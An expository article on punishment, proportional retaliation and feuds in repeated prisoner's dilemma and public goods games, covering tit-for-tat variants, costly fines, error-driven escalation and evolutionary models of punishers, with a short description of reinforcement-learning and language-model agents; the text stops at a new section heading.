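# Punishment and proportional retaliation in repeated cooperation among learning agents

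## The games, the kinds of punishment and the question

In the study of cooperation, punishment is a response that leaves someone worse off for having broken a cooperative rule. Research on it comes mostly from game theory, evolutionary biology and experimental economics, and more recently from computer science, where programs that learn from experience face the same problem as people. Everyone in a group can gain if all contribute to a common benefit, but each member gains more by holding back while the others contribute. When the same parties meet repeatedly, those who contributed can make holding back less rewarding, either by refusing to cooperate with the offender or by giving up some of their own payoff to reduce the offender's.

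Punishment supports norms, which are shared rules whose breach others are disposed to sanction. These rules need not be good. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), a review of the evidence, notes theoretical work showing that punishment can maintain any behaviour within a group. Even when the rule is good, punishment uses up resources, and those punished may retaliate. It also sometimes falls on people who cooperated, which researchers call antisocial punishment. The question is when punishment keeps a cooperative norm stable, when it leads to a feud, and how much depends on fitting the response to the offence. Most of the evidence comes from two simple games.

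### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual letters for the payoffs. Both players get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The name "punishment" is unfortunate, because P is just the poor payoff from mutual defection, whether or not either player was punishing the other.

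Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don’t punish*, used a version that is easy to follow. Cooperating means paying 1 unit so that the other player receives 3. Defecting means taking 1 unit from the other player. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −2 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

Defecting brings a player 2 units more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about the current round defects. Two such players get nothing, although they would get 2 units each if both cooperated. Some definitions of the game also require steady cooperation to bring more than taking turns at exploiting each other. It does here, because taking turns brings each player an average of 1 unit a round.

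Repetition matters because a player who defects today can lose the other player's cooperation tomorrow. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. In theory, selfish players who know that round 100 is the last will defect in it whatever happened before, because defecting then has no later consequences. Round 99 therefore can't influence round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, experimenters often leave the number of rounds uncertain. Dreber and colleagues told their participants that after every round there was a 75% chance of another, which makes the average game four rounds long.

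In part of that experiment, players could also pay 1 unit in any round to take 4 from the other player. A player who had just suffered a defection could thus respond in two ways. Defecting in return is retaliation by withdrawal, which gains the retaliator 1 unit and takes 1 from the other player. Paying 1 unit to take 4 is costly punishment. Both responses deny the other player the 3 units that cooperation would have brought. Costly punishment hurts the target more, but it leaves the punisher 2 units worse off than defecting would.

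Raihani and Bshary prefer to keep the word "punishment" for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a while, because withholding help is easy to explain in evolutionary terms, whereas harming others at a loss to oneself is a puzzle. The distinction is sound, but the two responses still need comparing, since either can give an offender a reason to behave differently.

### The public goods game and the price of a fine

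With more than two players, researchers mostly use the public goods game. Each player chooses how much to put into a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and all players receive equal shares of it whether they contributed or not. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, made standard, four players start each round with 20 tokens. Every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so that a player's payoff is

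20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, because only 0.4 comes back to them, but the group gains 0.6 because its four members receive 1.6 in total. This creates a dilemma because a selfish player in a single round contributes nothing, while the group does best when everybody contributes everything.

Suppose three players contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes none. The fourth keeps 20 tokens that would have returned only 8 if contributed, so it gains 12. A fine must therefore exceed 12 tokens to make free riding unprofitable. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, likewise set the penalty in their evolutionary simulations above the gain from free riding.

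The cost of such a fine depends on the rules for imposing it. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016), players could spend one token to remove three from someone else. A fine of 12 therefore costs the punishers 4 tokens in total, and the group loses 16. If the free rider had contributed 20 tokens, the group would have received 32, a net gain of 12. The fine thus destroys as much as the group would gain from about 1.3 rounds of that player's full contribution. But a fine of 12 only makes the free rider indifferent between contributing and free riding. Players could spend only whole tokens, so the smallest fine that deters costs 5 and removes 15. It destroys 20 tokens, which is the group's gain from about 1.7 rounds of full contribution by that player.

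| What happens in the round | The fourth player gets | Each of the other three gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| The fourth contributes nothing | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The same, and the others share the cost of a 12-token fine | 32 | about 22.7 | 100 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Other experiments price punishment differently. In Fehr and Gächter's design, each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth, so a point would take 4.4 tokens from the lone free rider in the table but only 2.4 from a contributor. Raihani and Bshary regard such percentage fines as a confound, because they let a punisher take more from a defector than from a fellow cooperator, and someone who only wants to get ahead of richer players would also punish the defector. Results from games with different prices are therefore not directly comparable.

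Withdrawal works poorly in a group. If one of the three contributors stops contributing in protest, the free rider loses 8 tokens, but so do the two remaining contributors, who drop from 24 to 16. The protester now earns 36, as much as the original free rider, and to the others the protest looks like more free riding. If all three contributors withdraw, the group falls to 80 tokens a round and stays there until somebody starts contributing again. Krasnow and colleagues call the side effects of withdrawal devastating for these reasons. A fine targets only the offender and doesn't shrink the pool. But withdrawal requires no special motive, because the player who withdraws saves tokens by doing so.

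### Who pays for the punishing

Suppose one contributor spends the full 4 tokens to punish the free rider, who contributes fully from then on. Each of the three original contributors now gets 32 tokens a round instead of 24. The punisher has spent 4 tokens to gain 8 a round, but the other two gain the same 8 without spending anything. They are second-order free riders, who enjoy the cooperation that punishment secures but leave others to pay for the punishment. If everybody waits for somebody else to act, the free rider goes unpunished. Punishing the people who fail to punish does not obviously help, since that costs something too and people are again tempted to leave it to others.

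The difficulty is more serious in larger groups. In the group of four, the punisher recovers the cost within one round if the offender reforms. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma, in which a player profits from acting even if no one else does but would rather someone else acted. Raihani and Bshary think that much punishment has this form. If the same pool is shared among 40 players, each token returns only 0.04 to each of them. A free rider then gains 19.2 tokens by withholding 20, and a fine of that size costs the punisher 6.4. The reformed player's contributions bring the punisher only 0.8 a round, so a lone punisher needs eight rounds to recover the cost. In large groups, punishers therefore depend on sharing the cost, on some private benefit such as a reputation for toughness, or on a taste for punishing.

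Some people contribute but never punish, and others free ride while supporting sanctions against free riders. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, argued that the hypocrisy of the second group may help collective action get started. The analysis found that cooperation in sanctioning was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the underlying task, which suggests that second-order free riding is not always a harder problem than free riding on the task itself.

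### Three questions that need separate answers

Writers who ask whether punishment "works" may mean any of three things.

- Does punishment raise cooperation? The measure is how often players cooperate, or how much they contribute.
- Does it raise total payoff, once the losses of the punished and the costs of the punishers are subtracted?
- Does the resulting pattern survive errors and newcomers?

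Punishment can raise contributions without raising the group's total earnings. A free rider might contribute fully after each fine, then lapse in the following round and need another fine. Average contributions rise, because this player now gives 20 tokens every second round instead of none. But the group's total alternates between 100 and 128, an average of 114, and it would have been 116 if the group had tolerated the free riding. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports a similar pattern in laboratory groups, where individually imposed sanctions raise contributions but usually bring little or no net gain in efficiency.

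The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the fines. If the other three players would have kept contributing, the fines in this example reduce the group's earnings by an average of 2 tokens a round. If they would have stopped, the group would have earned 80 tokens a round, and the fines add an average of 34. Much of the disagreement over whether punishment benefits the group comes from this choice of baseline and from how many rounds the players have to recover their early losses.

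Errors and newcomers are a separate test because a pattern of play can look excellent until something disturbs it. A player may try to contribute and fail, or may contribute while the others misread what happened. Someone may join who does not know the rule, or who knows it but has never been fined. Cooperators who do not punish are a less visible threat. They do the group no harm while everybody contributes, but if they gradually replace the punishers, nobody punishes the next free rider. An experiment of ten rounds with a fixed set of players measures contributions well and can measure payoffs, but it gives little information about how a group handles these disturbances. Evolutionary models and long computer simulations are better suited to studying them, but they have to assume how the players behave.

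### Corrective and escalating punishment

Punishment is corrective when it stops once the offender's behaviour changes. It is escalating when each act of punishment provokes another, even if the acts don't become more severe. An influential definition from biology, by Clutton-Brock and Parker, includes correction in the meaning of punishment. In this definition, which Raihani and Bshary take as their starting point, an individual cheats, the victim accepts a loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then treats the victim better. This is a poor definition for studying how often punishment corrects behaviour, because it excludes every case where punishment fails to do so. It seems better to define costly punishment by the act alone, as giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's, and then observe what follows.

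Players may respond to punishment with counter-punishment, which means punishing someone because they punished you. Andrighetto and colleagues gave their players a separate stage for it. Each player learned who had fined them and could then spend tokens to fine those players in return, again removing three tokens for each one spent. A feud is a series of such counter-punishments that continues after the original offence has been answered. A fine of 12 tokens destroys 16, including the 4 spent to impose it, so three such fines destroy 48, which is all that the four players gain from a round of full cooperation.

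The same fine can start either course, depending largely on whether the person fined sees it as a response to an offence or as a new offence. Andrighetto and colleagues suspect that laboratory games make the second reading too easy, because players are fined without the reproach or explanation that accompanies punishment in ordinary life, and may take revenge for a fine they do not recognise as legitimate.

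Proportional retaliation means that the response grows with the offence, though people who use the term may have quite different scales in mind. In the worked example, a player gains 0.6 tokens for each token withheld, so a fine of 0.9 tokens for each token withheld always takes away more than the gain. The fine is 4.5 tokens for withholding five and 18 for withholding all twenty. A flat fine of 13 tokens would also deter any purely selfish player, but it is harsh on someone who withheld only five, and it gives a player who has decided to withhold some tokens no reason not to withhold them all.

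Punishers can also scale the response to the number of past offences. A player might lose 3 tokens the first time, 6 the second and 15 the third. The first fine is too small to cancel a gain of 12, so it serves mainly as a warning, and the larger fines that follow provide the deterrent. A graduated sanction is a penalty that starts small and grows with the seriousness of the offence, its repetition, or both. Counting repetitions requires a record of who did what. Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented this by shuffling the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that nobody could follow one person from round to round. Andrighetto and colleagues instead gave each player a fixed number for all 30 rounds, which allowed players to treat someone's fifth offence differently from their first.

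The remaining scale is the most recent loss. A player who loses 12 tokens takes 12 in return, whatever the original offence was. If both sides follow this rule exactly, the exchange has no natural end. If each returns three quarters of what it received, the punishments shrink towards zero, and if each returns a quarter more, they grow until someone runs out of tokens. Both players may sincerely believe that they are responding in proportion, since each counts the other's latest punishment as the offence. Proportional punishment can stay corrective only if the players agree on which act it should be proportional to.

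### Learning agents

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to payoffs or to what it has observed of others. Two sorts have become common in this research. The first, the reinforcement learner, usually begins with no idea of fairness or revenge. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually chooses more often the actions that brought higher rewards, commonly over many thousands of rounds. A fine affects it only by lowering its reward. It discovers punishment only by trying it. Punishing lowers its own reward at once, while any benefit comes later, through a change in another agent's behaviour. Because it keeps trying actions at random to learn, it also defects by accident throughout training.

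A language-model agent is a program built on a model trained on a very large body of human writing, so it starts the game with human ideas about cheating, retaliation and forgiveness. In most experiments its internal settings stay fixed during play. It adapts by reading the rules and the record of earlier rounds, so it may change its behaviour after a single fine, a threat or an apology. Rewording the instructions can also change its behaviour, even when the payoffs stay the same. The two sorts of agent overlap, since developers also train language models by reinforcement.

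## Theory of retaliation by withdrawing cooperation

Much of the theory of repeated games concerns retaliation by withdrawing cooperation, and its results are fairly exact. Retaliation must reach a certain strength to deter a selfish player, but if it exceeds a second threshold, one mistake can set off an endless exchange of defections.

The calculations here use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c = 1 and the other player gains b = 3, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. Two cooperators therefore get 2 units each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Dreber and colleagues used a game with the same structure, but with b = 4 and c = 2.

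### Why the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation

The harshest rule is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. If both players use this rule, each gets 2 units a round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 units and nothing after that. Cooperating is therefore better if 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3. In general, w must exceed c/b, where c is the amount a player gives up by cooperating and b is the amount the other player gains.

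This is a simple case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it for games in general. If the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them, the outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 0, because a player who always defects never gets less.

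Many outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose player A cooperates in every round and player B only in every second round. A averages 0.5 units a round and B averages 2.5. B is exploiting A, but A still does better than under mutual defection, so the threat of permanent retaliation can hold both players to this arrangement when w is 0.8 or more. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is one for every frequency of mutual cooperation between never and always. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which of these outcomes a population will reach. The folk theorem explains how retaliation can protect a cooperative norm, but the same retaliation would protect an unequal or wasteful norm equally well.

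### Whether players would carry out the threat

Retaliation can't undo a defection, so the victim may do better by not retaliating. If the other player can foresee this, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter defection. Game theorists therefore look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which following the strategy is in each player's interest after every possible history, including histories that wouldn't occur if everyone followed it.

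As Fudenberg and Maskin explain, the simplest proof of the folk theorem fails this test in many games, because holding down an offender's payoff forever may also hurt the punishers. Punishers then need a reason to punish, such as the fear that others will punish them if they don't, and those others need a reason in turn. For games with more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this problem by rewarding players afterwards for punishing. This addresses second-order free riding, but it requires everybody to know who punished and to agree on the reward.

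Permanent retaliation is a credible threat in the prisoner's dilemma because, if both players expect defection from then on, defecting is the best either can do. Imposing a fine, by contrast, always leaves the punisher worse off at the time.

Much shorter retaliation is also credible and often enough to deter defection. Suppose both players respond to any defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. The offender gains 1 unit by defecting and loses 2 in each retaliation round. One retaliation round deters defection if w is at least 1/2, and two rounds do if w is at least about 0.37. Permanent retaliation lowers the requirement only to 1/3, so the extra severity deters very few additional players, and it ends cooperation for good even if the original defection was a mistake.

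The length of retaliation can also depend on the offender's record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes gradual tit-for-tat, a strategy that answers each new offence with a longer run of defections and then cooperates twice so that the other player can resume cooperation. It won tournaments against a selection of previously successful strategies, but such results depend heavily on which strategies take part.

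*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) extended limited retaliation to games with a deadline. In a revision game, players choose actions in advance and can change them only at random moments, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. Bidders in an online auction are in roughly this position. The players follow a plan that becomes less cooperative as the deadline approaches. If either player departs from it, both switch to defection for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the plan. If the fraction is one quarter and an hour remains, retaliation lasts fifteen minutes. The threat works because the deadline may arrive before either player has another chance to revise.

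Hao and colleagues derived the condition for this to be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is that the expected loss from retaliation must outweigh the gain from deviating. They also found it more robust than permanent retaliation, the only kind of strategy offered in earlier work on revision games. The retaliation is limited but not proportional in the sense used here, because its length depends on the time left and not on the size of the offence.

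Under tit-for-tat, the best-known rule, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries whose authors all knew the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving afterwards and being easy to understand. It has done less well in later tournaments, coming fourteenth out of fifty in one that closely followed Axelrod's rules.

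Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose both players use it and one defects. If the victim retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the victim's payoffs alternate between 3 and −1. If the victim keeps cooperating, both return to 2 a round. Retaliating is better for the victim only when w is below 1/3, but the threat deters defection only when w is above 1/3, so a selfish player would not want to carry it out in any game where it works. The problem matters less for a program that can't reconsider its rule, or for people who enjoy getting even.

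### The range between c/b and 1

Tit-for-tat belongs to a family of rules defined by two probabilities. A player cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the other defected. The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, measures how much the other player's last move changes the probability of cooperating. A tit-for-tat player has p = 1 and q = 0, so r = 1. Players who always cooperate or always defect have r = 0.

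Wolfe and Plotkin show how r determines whether cooperating pays. In a very long game, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and is likelier to do so by r₂ after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Player 1 receives b whenever player 2 cooperates and pays c for each cooperation of their own. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

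bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 can't change the first term. The second rises with x₁ if br₂ is greater than c, because each extra cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by c and brings back a fraction r₂ of a cooperation worth b. Player 1 therefore does better by cooperating with any player whose r is above c/b, which is 1/3 in this game. If the game may end after any round, the other player gets a chance to reciprocate only with probability w, so r must exceed c/(bw).

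Mistakes set the upper limit on r. Suppose two players have the same r and one defects by accident. The other's chance of cooperating in the next round falls by r. This lowers the first player's chance in the following round by r², then the other's by r³, and so on. Counting the original mistake, the pair loses on average 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) cooperations. That is 1.5 when r is 1/3 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1, the disturbance never dies out.

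When two identical players make regular mistakes, setting x₁ = x₂ in the first equation gives the share of rounds in which each cooperates, x = q/(1 − r). Suppose 1% of moves come out as the opposite of what the player intended. A tit-for-tat player then has p = 0.99, q = 0.01 and r = 0.98, so x is 0.01/0.02, or one half. Two players who both want to cooperate end up doing no better than if they had tossed coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this is true at any error rate above zero and below one half. Rarer errors lengthen the spells of cooperation and retaliation without changing the share of time spent in each.

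Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes cooperates after a defection. With q at about 0.66 and the same 1% error rate, r is 1/3 and the two players cooperate 98.5% of the time. The table gives intermediate cases with p kept at 0.99.

| Degree of reciprocity (r) | Partner's net loss from withholding one cooperation | Cooperation between two such players |
|---|---|---|
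| 0 (always tries to cooperate) | −1 (a gain) | 99% |
| 1/3 (generous tit-for-tat) | 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 90% |
| 0.98 (tit-for-tat) | 1.94 | 50% |

Almost all of the loss in cooperation occurs when r is near the top of its range. Raising r from 1/3 to 0.5 creates a real deterrent and lowers cooperation by half a percentage point, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds little deterrence and lowers cooperation by forty points.

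In this game players either cooperate fully or not at all, so they can moderate their response only by leaving some offences unpunished. If they could choose how much help to give, the same equations would apply, with r as the amount by which a player cuts their own help for each unit the other withholds. The range from c/b to 1 therefore means that a player should retaliate in proportion to the offence, but by a smaller amount.

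### How much generosity is safe

The lower end of the range, r = c/b, is risky because a partner then gets the same payoff whatever they do. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call strategies with this property equalizers. Two players using them are in equilibrium, but neither would lose anything by switching. If some members of a population drift towards unconditional cooperation, the average r falls below c/b and defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

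The right level of generosity also depends on the payoffs. In 1985, the economist Per Molander calculated how often players can forgive defections without letting a stingier strategy gain from it. The limit is 2/3 of defections in the present game, but only 1/3 with the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0).

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund asked whether such generosity would evolve. In their simulations, players with different values of p and q met repeatedly, and strategies that earned more became more common. Wolfe and Plotkin report that these populations usually ended in unconditional defection, and Sigmund told Discover magazine that generous cooperation was by no means the usual outcome. Occasionally tit-for-tat players displaced the defectors, and then generous players, who fell into mutual retaliation less often, displaced the tit-for-tat players. Generous players could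 not have displaced the defectors themselves, because defectors exploit them. A later study added a steady supply of new strategies and found that cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. These simulations do not show whether agents that learn for themselves would fare better than these imitators.

The more often players make errors, the less they can forgive and still keep out defectors. Boyd and Mathew (2021) calculated the highest rate of forgiveness that keeps out defectors when b is three times c and the chance of another round is 95%. It is about 0.6 when errors are rare but below 0.4 when they are common. Errors lower r because they make a player treat cooperators and defectors more alike, so the player has to forgive less to bring r back above the threshold. If a third or more of all moves in this game are errors, even tit-for-tat has an r of 1/3 or less and no longer deters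 defection. The common advice to forgive more when there is noise is therefore sound only when the noise is moderate. In one tournament with errors in 10% of moves, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21, behind a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

### Accepting deserved retaliation

Generosity limits the damage from mistakes by weakening the response to every defection. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, retaliates in full, but only against unjustified defections. In the version that Boerlijst and colleagues analyse, each player has a good or a bad standing. Cooperating always brings good standing. Defecting brings bad standing, unless the defector was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. A contrite player defects only in that situation.

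Suppose players A and B are both contrite, and A defects by mistake. A gets 3 units, B loses 1, and A falls into bad standing. In the next round B retaliates while A cooperates, so B gets 3 and A loses 1. B stays in good standing because its defection was justified, and A regains good standing by cooperating. From the third round both cooperate again. Each has received 2 units over the first two rounds instead of the 4 that mutual cooperation would have given, so A has not profited from the mistake.

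A feud starts only if a player treats the first retaliation as a new offence. A contrite player retaliates against breaches but accepts deserved punishment, so it cannot start a feud. If it defects by mistake, the other player retaliates once, in full, and the exchange stops. However, one player's contrition does not end feuds that begin with the other player's mistake. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, a contrite partner retaliates, the tit-for-tat player copies the retaliation, and the contrite partner treats this as a new offence. The two then take turns defecting until another error interrupts them.

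| Rule that both players use | After one mistaken defection | Cooperation with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both defect from then on | about 1% |
| Fixed retaliation of one round | Both defect once, then cooperate | about 97% |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | The victim usually lets it pass | 98.5% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | The victim defects once and the offender accepts it | about 98% |

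These figures are long-run averages, and they assume both players see every move correctly. Contrite tit-for-tat does very well under that assumption. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each of two games, starting from populations of pure defectors, with an error in one move per thousand. In the game with a strong temptation to defect, 79 simulations ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. In the game with a weaker temptation, 71 did.

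The rule fails to maintain cooperation when players disagree about what happened. Suppose B cooperated but A believes that B defected. A retaliates, B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too, and each keeps regarding the other as the offender. The players then average 1 unit a round instead of 2, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake.

Boyd and Mathew think this kind of error is common because people judge their own conduct generously and often know little about each other's circumstances, but they note that nobody has measured how common it is. In their model, a player who believes the other has defected without cause calls in a third party to arbitrate. The accused falls into bad standing if the arbitrator agrees, and the accuser does if not. Either way, both players now know who must accept a defection in the next round, and after that they can cooperate again. The arbitrator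 can often be wrong, because the dispute ends when both players accept the ruling, but rulings must be accurate enough that honest players gain from the system. When b is three times c, rulings need to be right about 75% of the time if players' errors are rare and about 80% if they are common.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations with random errors in carrying out moves. Generous tit-for-tat did well among players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better among players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. They found that Pavlov, which repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one, was not robust. Contrition handles errors in carrying out moves well, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach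 is better when players misread each other's moves.

### The arithmetic of a feud

When players retaliate by withdrawing cooperation, r cannot exceed 1. At most, they pass a disturbance on at full strength, and once both have stopped cooperating, they have nothing left to withdraw. When they retaliate by doing harm, r can exceed 1, because each side can do more harm than it received.

If one side does harm h and each side then returns k times the harm it last received, the harm shrinks toward zero only if k is below 1. In that case the total harm is h + kh + k²h + … = h/(1 − k), which is 2h when k is 0.5 and 10h when k is 0.9.

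The size of the reply has a lower limit here too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 1 unit and the other player loses 3, so a reply has to return more than a third of the harm to make defecting unprofitable. The useful values of k again run from c/b to 1. The lower limit rises if defectors are caught only some of the time. If the chance of being caught is less than one in three, a reply smaller than the offence cannot deter them.

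Misjudging the harm can push a well-meant response out of this range. Suppose both sides intend to return 90% of the harm they receive, but each overestimates that harm by 25%, a kind of error that experimenters have looked for in people. The actual ratio is then 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. If the first harm is 12 tokens, the tenth reply is about 39 tokens, compared with about 4 if both sides had judged the harm accurately. Both sides could sincerely believe throughout that they were returning less harm than they received. With an error of this size, they would have to aim for less than 80% to make the replies shrink.

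One side alone can stop the harm from growing. Over a full exchange, the harm is multiplied by the product of the two sides' ratios. If one side returns 1.125 times the harm it receives and the other returns 0.8 times, the product is 0.9 and the harm gradually shrinks. In the meantime, the restrained side takes more harm than it returns. Its ratio must also stay above c/b, or the other side may gain by attacking.

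Contrition would end the exchange sooner, since the original offender would accept the first retaliation without retaliating in turn. That first retaliation could then even exceed the offence without causing escalation. But this depends on both sides agreeing about who offended first.

### Retaliation when nobody has offended

Players often cannot observe each other's moves and have to infer them from results. A firm that has agreed with a rival to keep prices high may see its sales fall and not know whether the rival secretly cut prices or customers bought less. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring.

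Suppose an alarm that both players can see goes off in 10% of rounds in which both cooperate and 80% of rounds in which one defects. The players agree that after each alarm both will defect for one round. This deters defection if the chance of another round is above about 0.77. Neither player then defects except to retaliate, so every alarm is false, and the players can work this out. They still have to retaliate, because if they ignored the alarm, defection would go unpunished.

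Even very patient players cooperate for ten rounds on average before a false alarm and then lose one round to retaliation, so their average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.8. If they retaliated for ten rounds instead of one, they would spend half of the game punishing each other for offences that nobody had committed. When false alarms are unavoidable, harsher retaliation lowers every player's payoff, so the best retaliation is the mildest that still deters defection. A severe threat does not lower payoffs when players see everything and make no mistakes, because nobody ever has to carry it out.

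Retaliation is easier to coordinate in this example because both players see the same alarm and so know when it is due. If each had a private alarm, one might retaliate when the other had noticed nothing wrong, and the other would mistake the retaliation for an offence.

### Whether players would renegotiate

Suppose two players rely on permanent retaliation and one of them defects. Both now expect to get 0 for the rest of the game, although they could get 2 a round if they agreed to resume cooperating. If they can talk, they have good reason to agree to this. But a player who expects this reconciliation has little to fear from defecting. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out the problem, because it only requires that neither player would gain by abandoning the plan alone, and here the two players abandon it together.

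Short mutual retaliation is open to the same objection. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids it because the victim profits from retaliating. When the offender cooperates and the victim defects, the victim gets 3 units, more than the 2 from immediate reconciliation, so it has no reason to waive the retaliation. The offender would prefer to avoid the loss, but refusing to cooperate only postpones it. By refusing, the offender saves 1 unit now but loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating is better whenever w is above 1/3.

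The objection is somewhat weaker if players doubt each other's promises after a breach, or if a victim who gives way once can expect more defections later. It is most serious when players can talk easily and the punishment leaves both sides worse off, as costly punishment does. Once the offence has happened, both would be better off if the victim accepted a believable promise of good behaviour instead of paying to punish.

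## Evolutionary models of costly punishment

Once an offence is over, a player who cares only about future payoffs has little reason to pay to fine the offender, so costly punishment is hard to explain as a calculated choice. In evolutionary models, each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, such as contributing and fining anyone who doesn't, rather than calculating what to do. Strategies that earn more become more common because their users have more offspring or others copy them. Occasionally, a member switches to another strategy at random. Researchers then ask whether strategies that include paying to fine others can spread and last.

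### Why punishers should disappear

In the same four-player public goods game, each player has 20 tokens, and a fine costs the punisher 5 tokens and removes 15 from the target. The population contains punishers, who contribute and fine defectors; plain cooperators, who contribute but never fine; and defectors. Punishers lose out in four steps.

1. While everybody contributes, punishers and plain cooperators both earn 32 tokens a round, so plain cooperators can become more common by chance.
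2. When a defector appears, only punishers pay for the fine, so plain cooperators earn slightly more on average and gradually replace them.
3. Once punishers are rare, most defectors keep their gain of 12 tokens and replace the plain cooperators.
4. A new punisher in a group with three defectors contributes 20 tokens, gets 8 back and spends 15 on fines, ending the round 7 tokens down. Defectors in other groups earn 20.

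Punishers can't spread among defectors while they are rare, and once established they lose out to cooperators who don't punish. These are separate problems, and most proposed solutions address only one.

Punishment can at least get started if it leaves the punisher better off. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that it does so in many laboratory games. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that such punishment can't exceed a modest frequency, because once a group has enough punishers to deter defection, another punisher only adds to the costs.

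### Punishing those who do not punish

Another solution is to treat failure to punish as an offence. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies, which punish defectors, people who don't punish defectors, and people who don't punish those non-punishers. When such strategies are common, people who cooperate but don't punish lose their advantage because they are punished too. A serious limitation, reflected in the title's "anything else", is that punishment would keep harmful behaviour just as stable, since the argument doesn't depend on contributions being useful. It also doesn't explain how moralistic strategies become common.

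Axelrod had simulated a similar idea in 1986, which he called metanorms: norms that require people to enforce other norms. His 20 players differed in boldness, which made them defect, and vengefulness, which made them punish defections they saw. When they could punish only defectors, the five runs of 100 generations ended very differently. When they could also punish those who let a defection pass, all five ended with few defections. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and got the opposite result when they ran it for longer, or slightly changed the payoffs or the mutation rate. The metanorm kept defection down for a while, but it was much less robust than it had appeared in Axelrod's five short runs.

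### Rare offences and competition between groups

Punishers pay only when someone defects. If each of the other three players defects in 1% of rounds, a lone punisher who fines every defection spends an average of 0.15 tokens a round, and 7.5 if they each defect in half of rounds. A contributor gives up the 12 tokens that unpunished defection would bring each round, however rare defectors are.

This matters for group selection, in which more successful groups displace others, or others copy them. Groups with many punishers cooperate more, and *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) explains that a modest advantage over other groups is enough to offset the small cost of punishing. If migration or copying makes the groups alike, however, selection between them has little effect, and the 0.15-token cost of punishing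 decides the outcome. Group selection also does not solve the problem facing the first punishers, who must punish often because offences are common in a group of defectors.

### Punishing only when enough others will join

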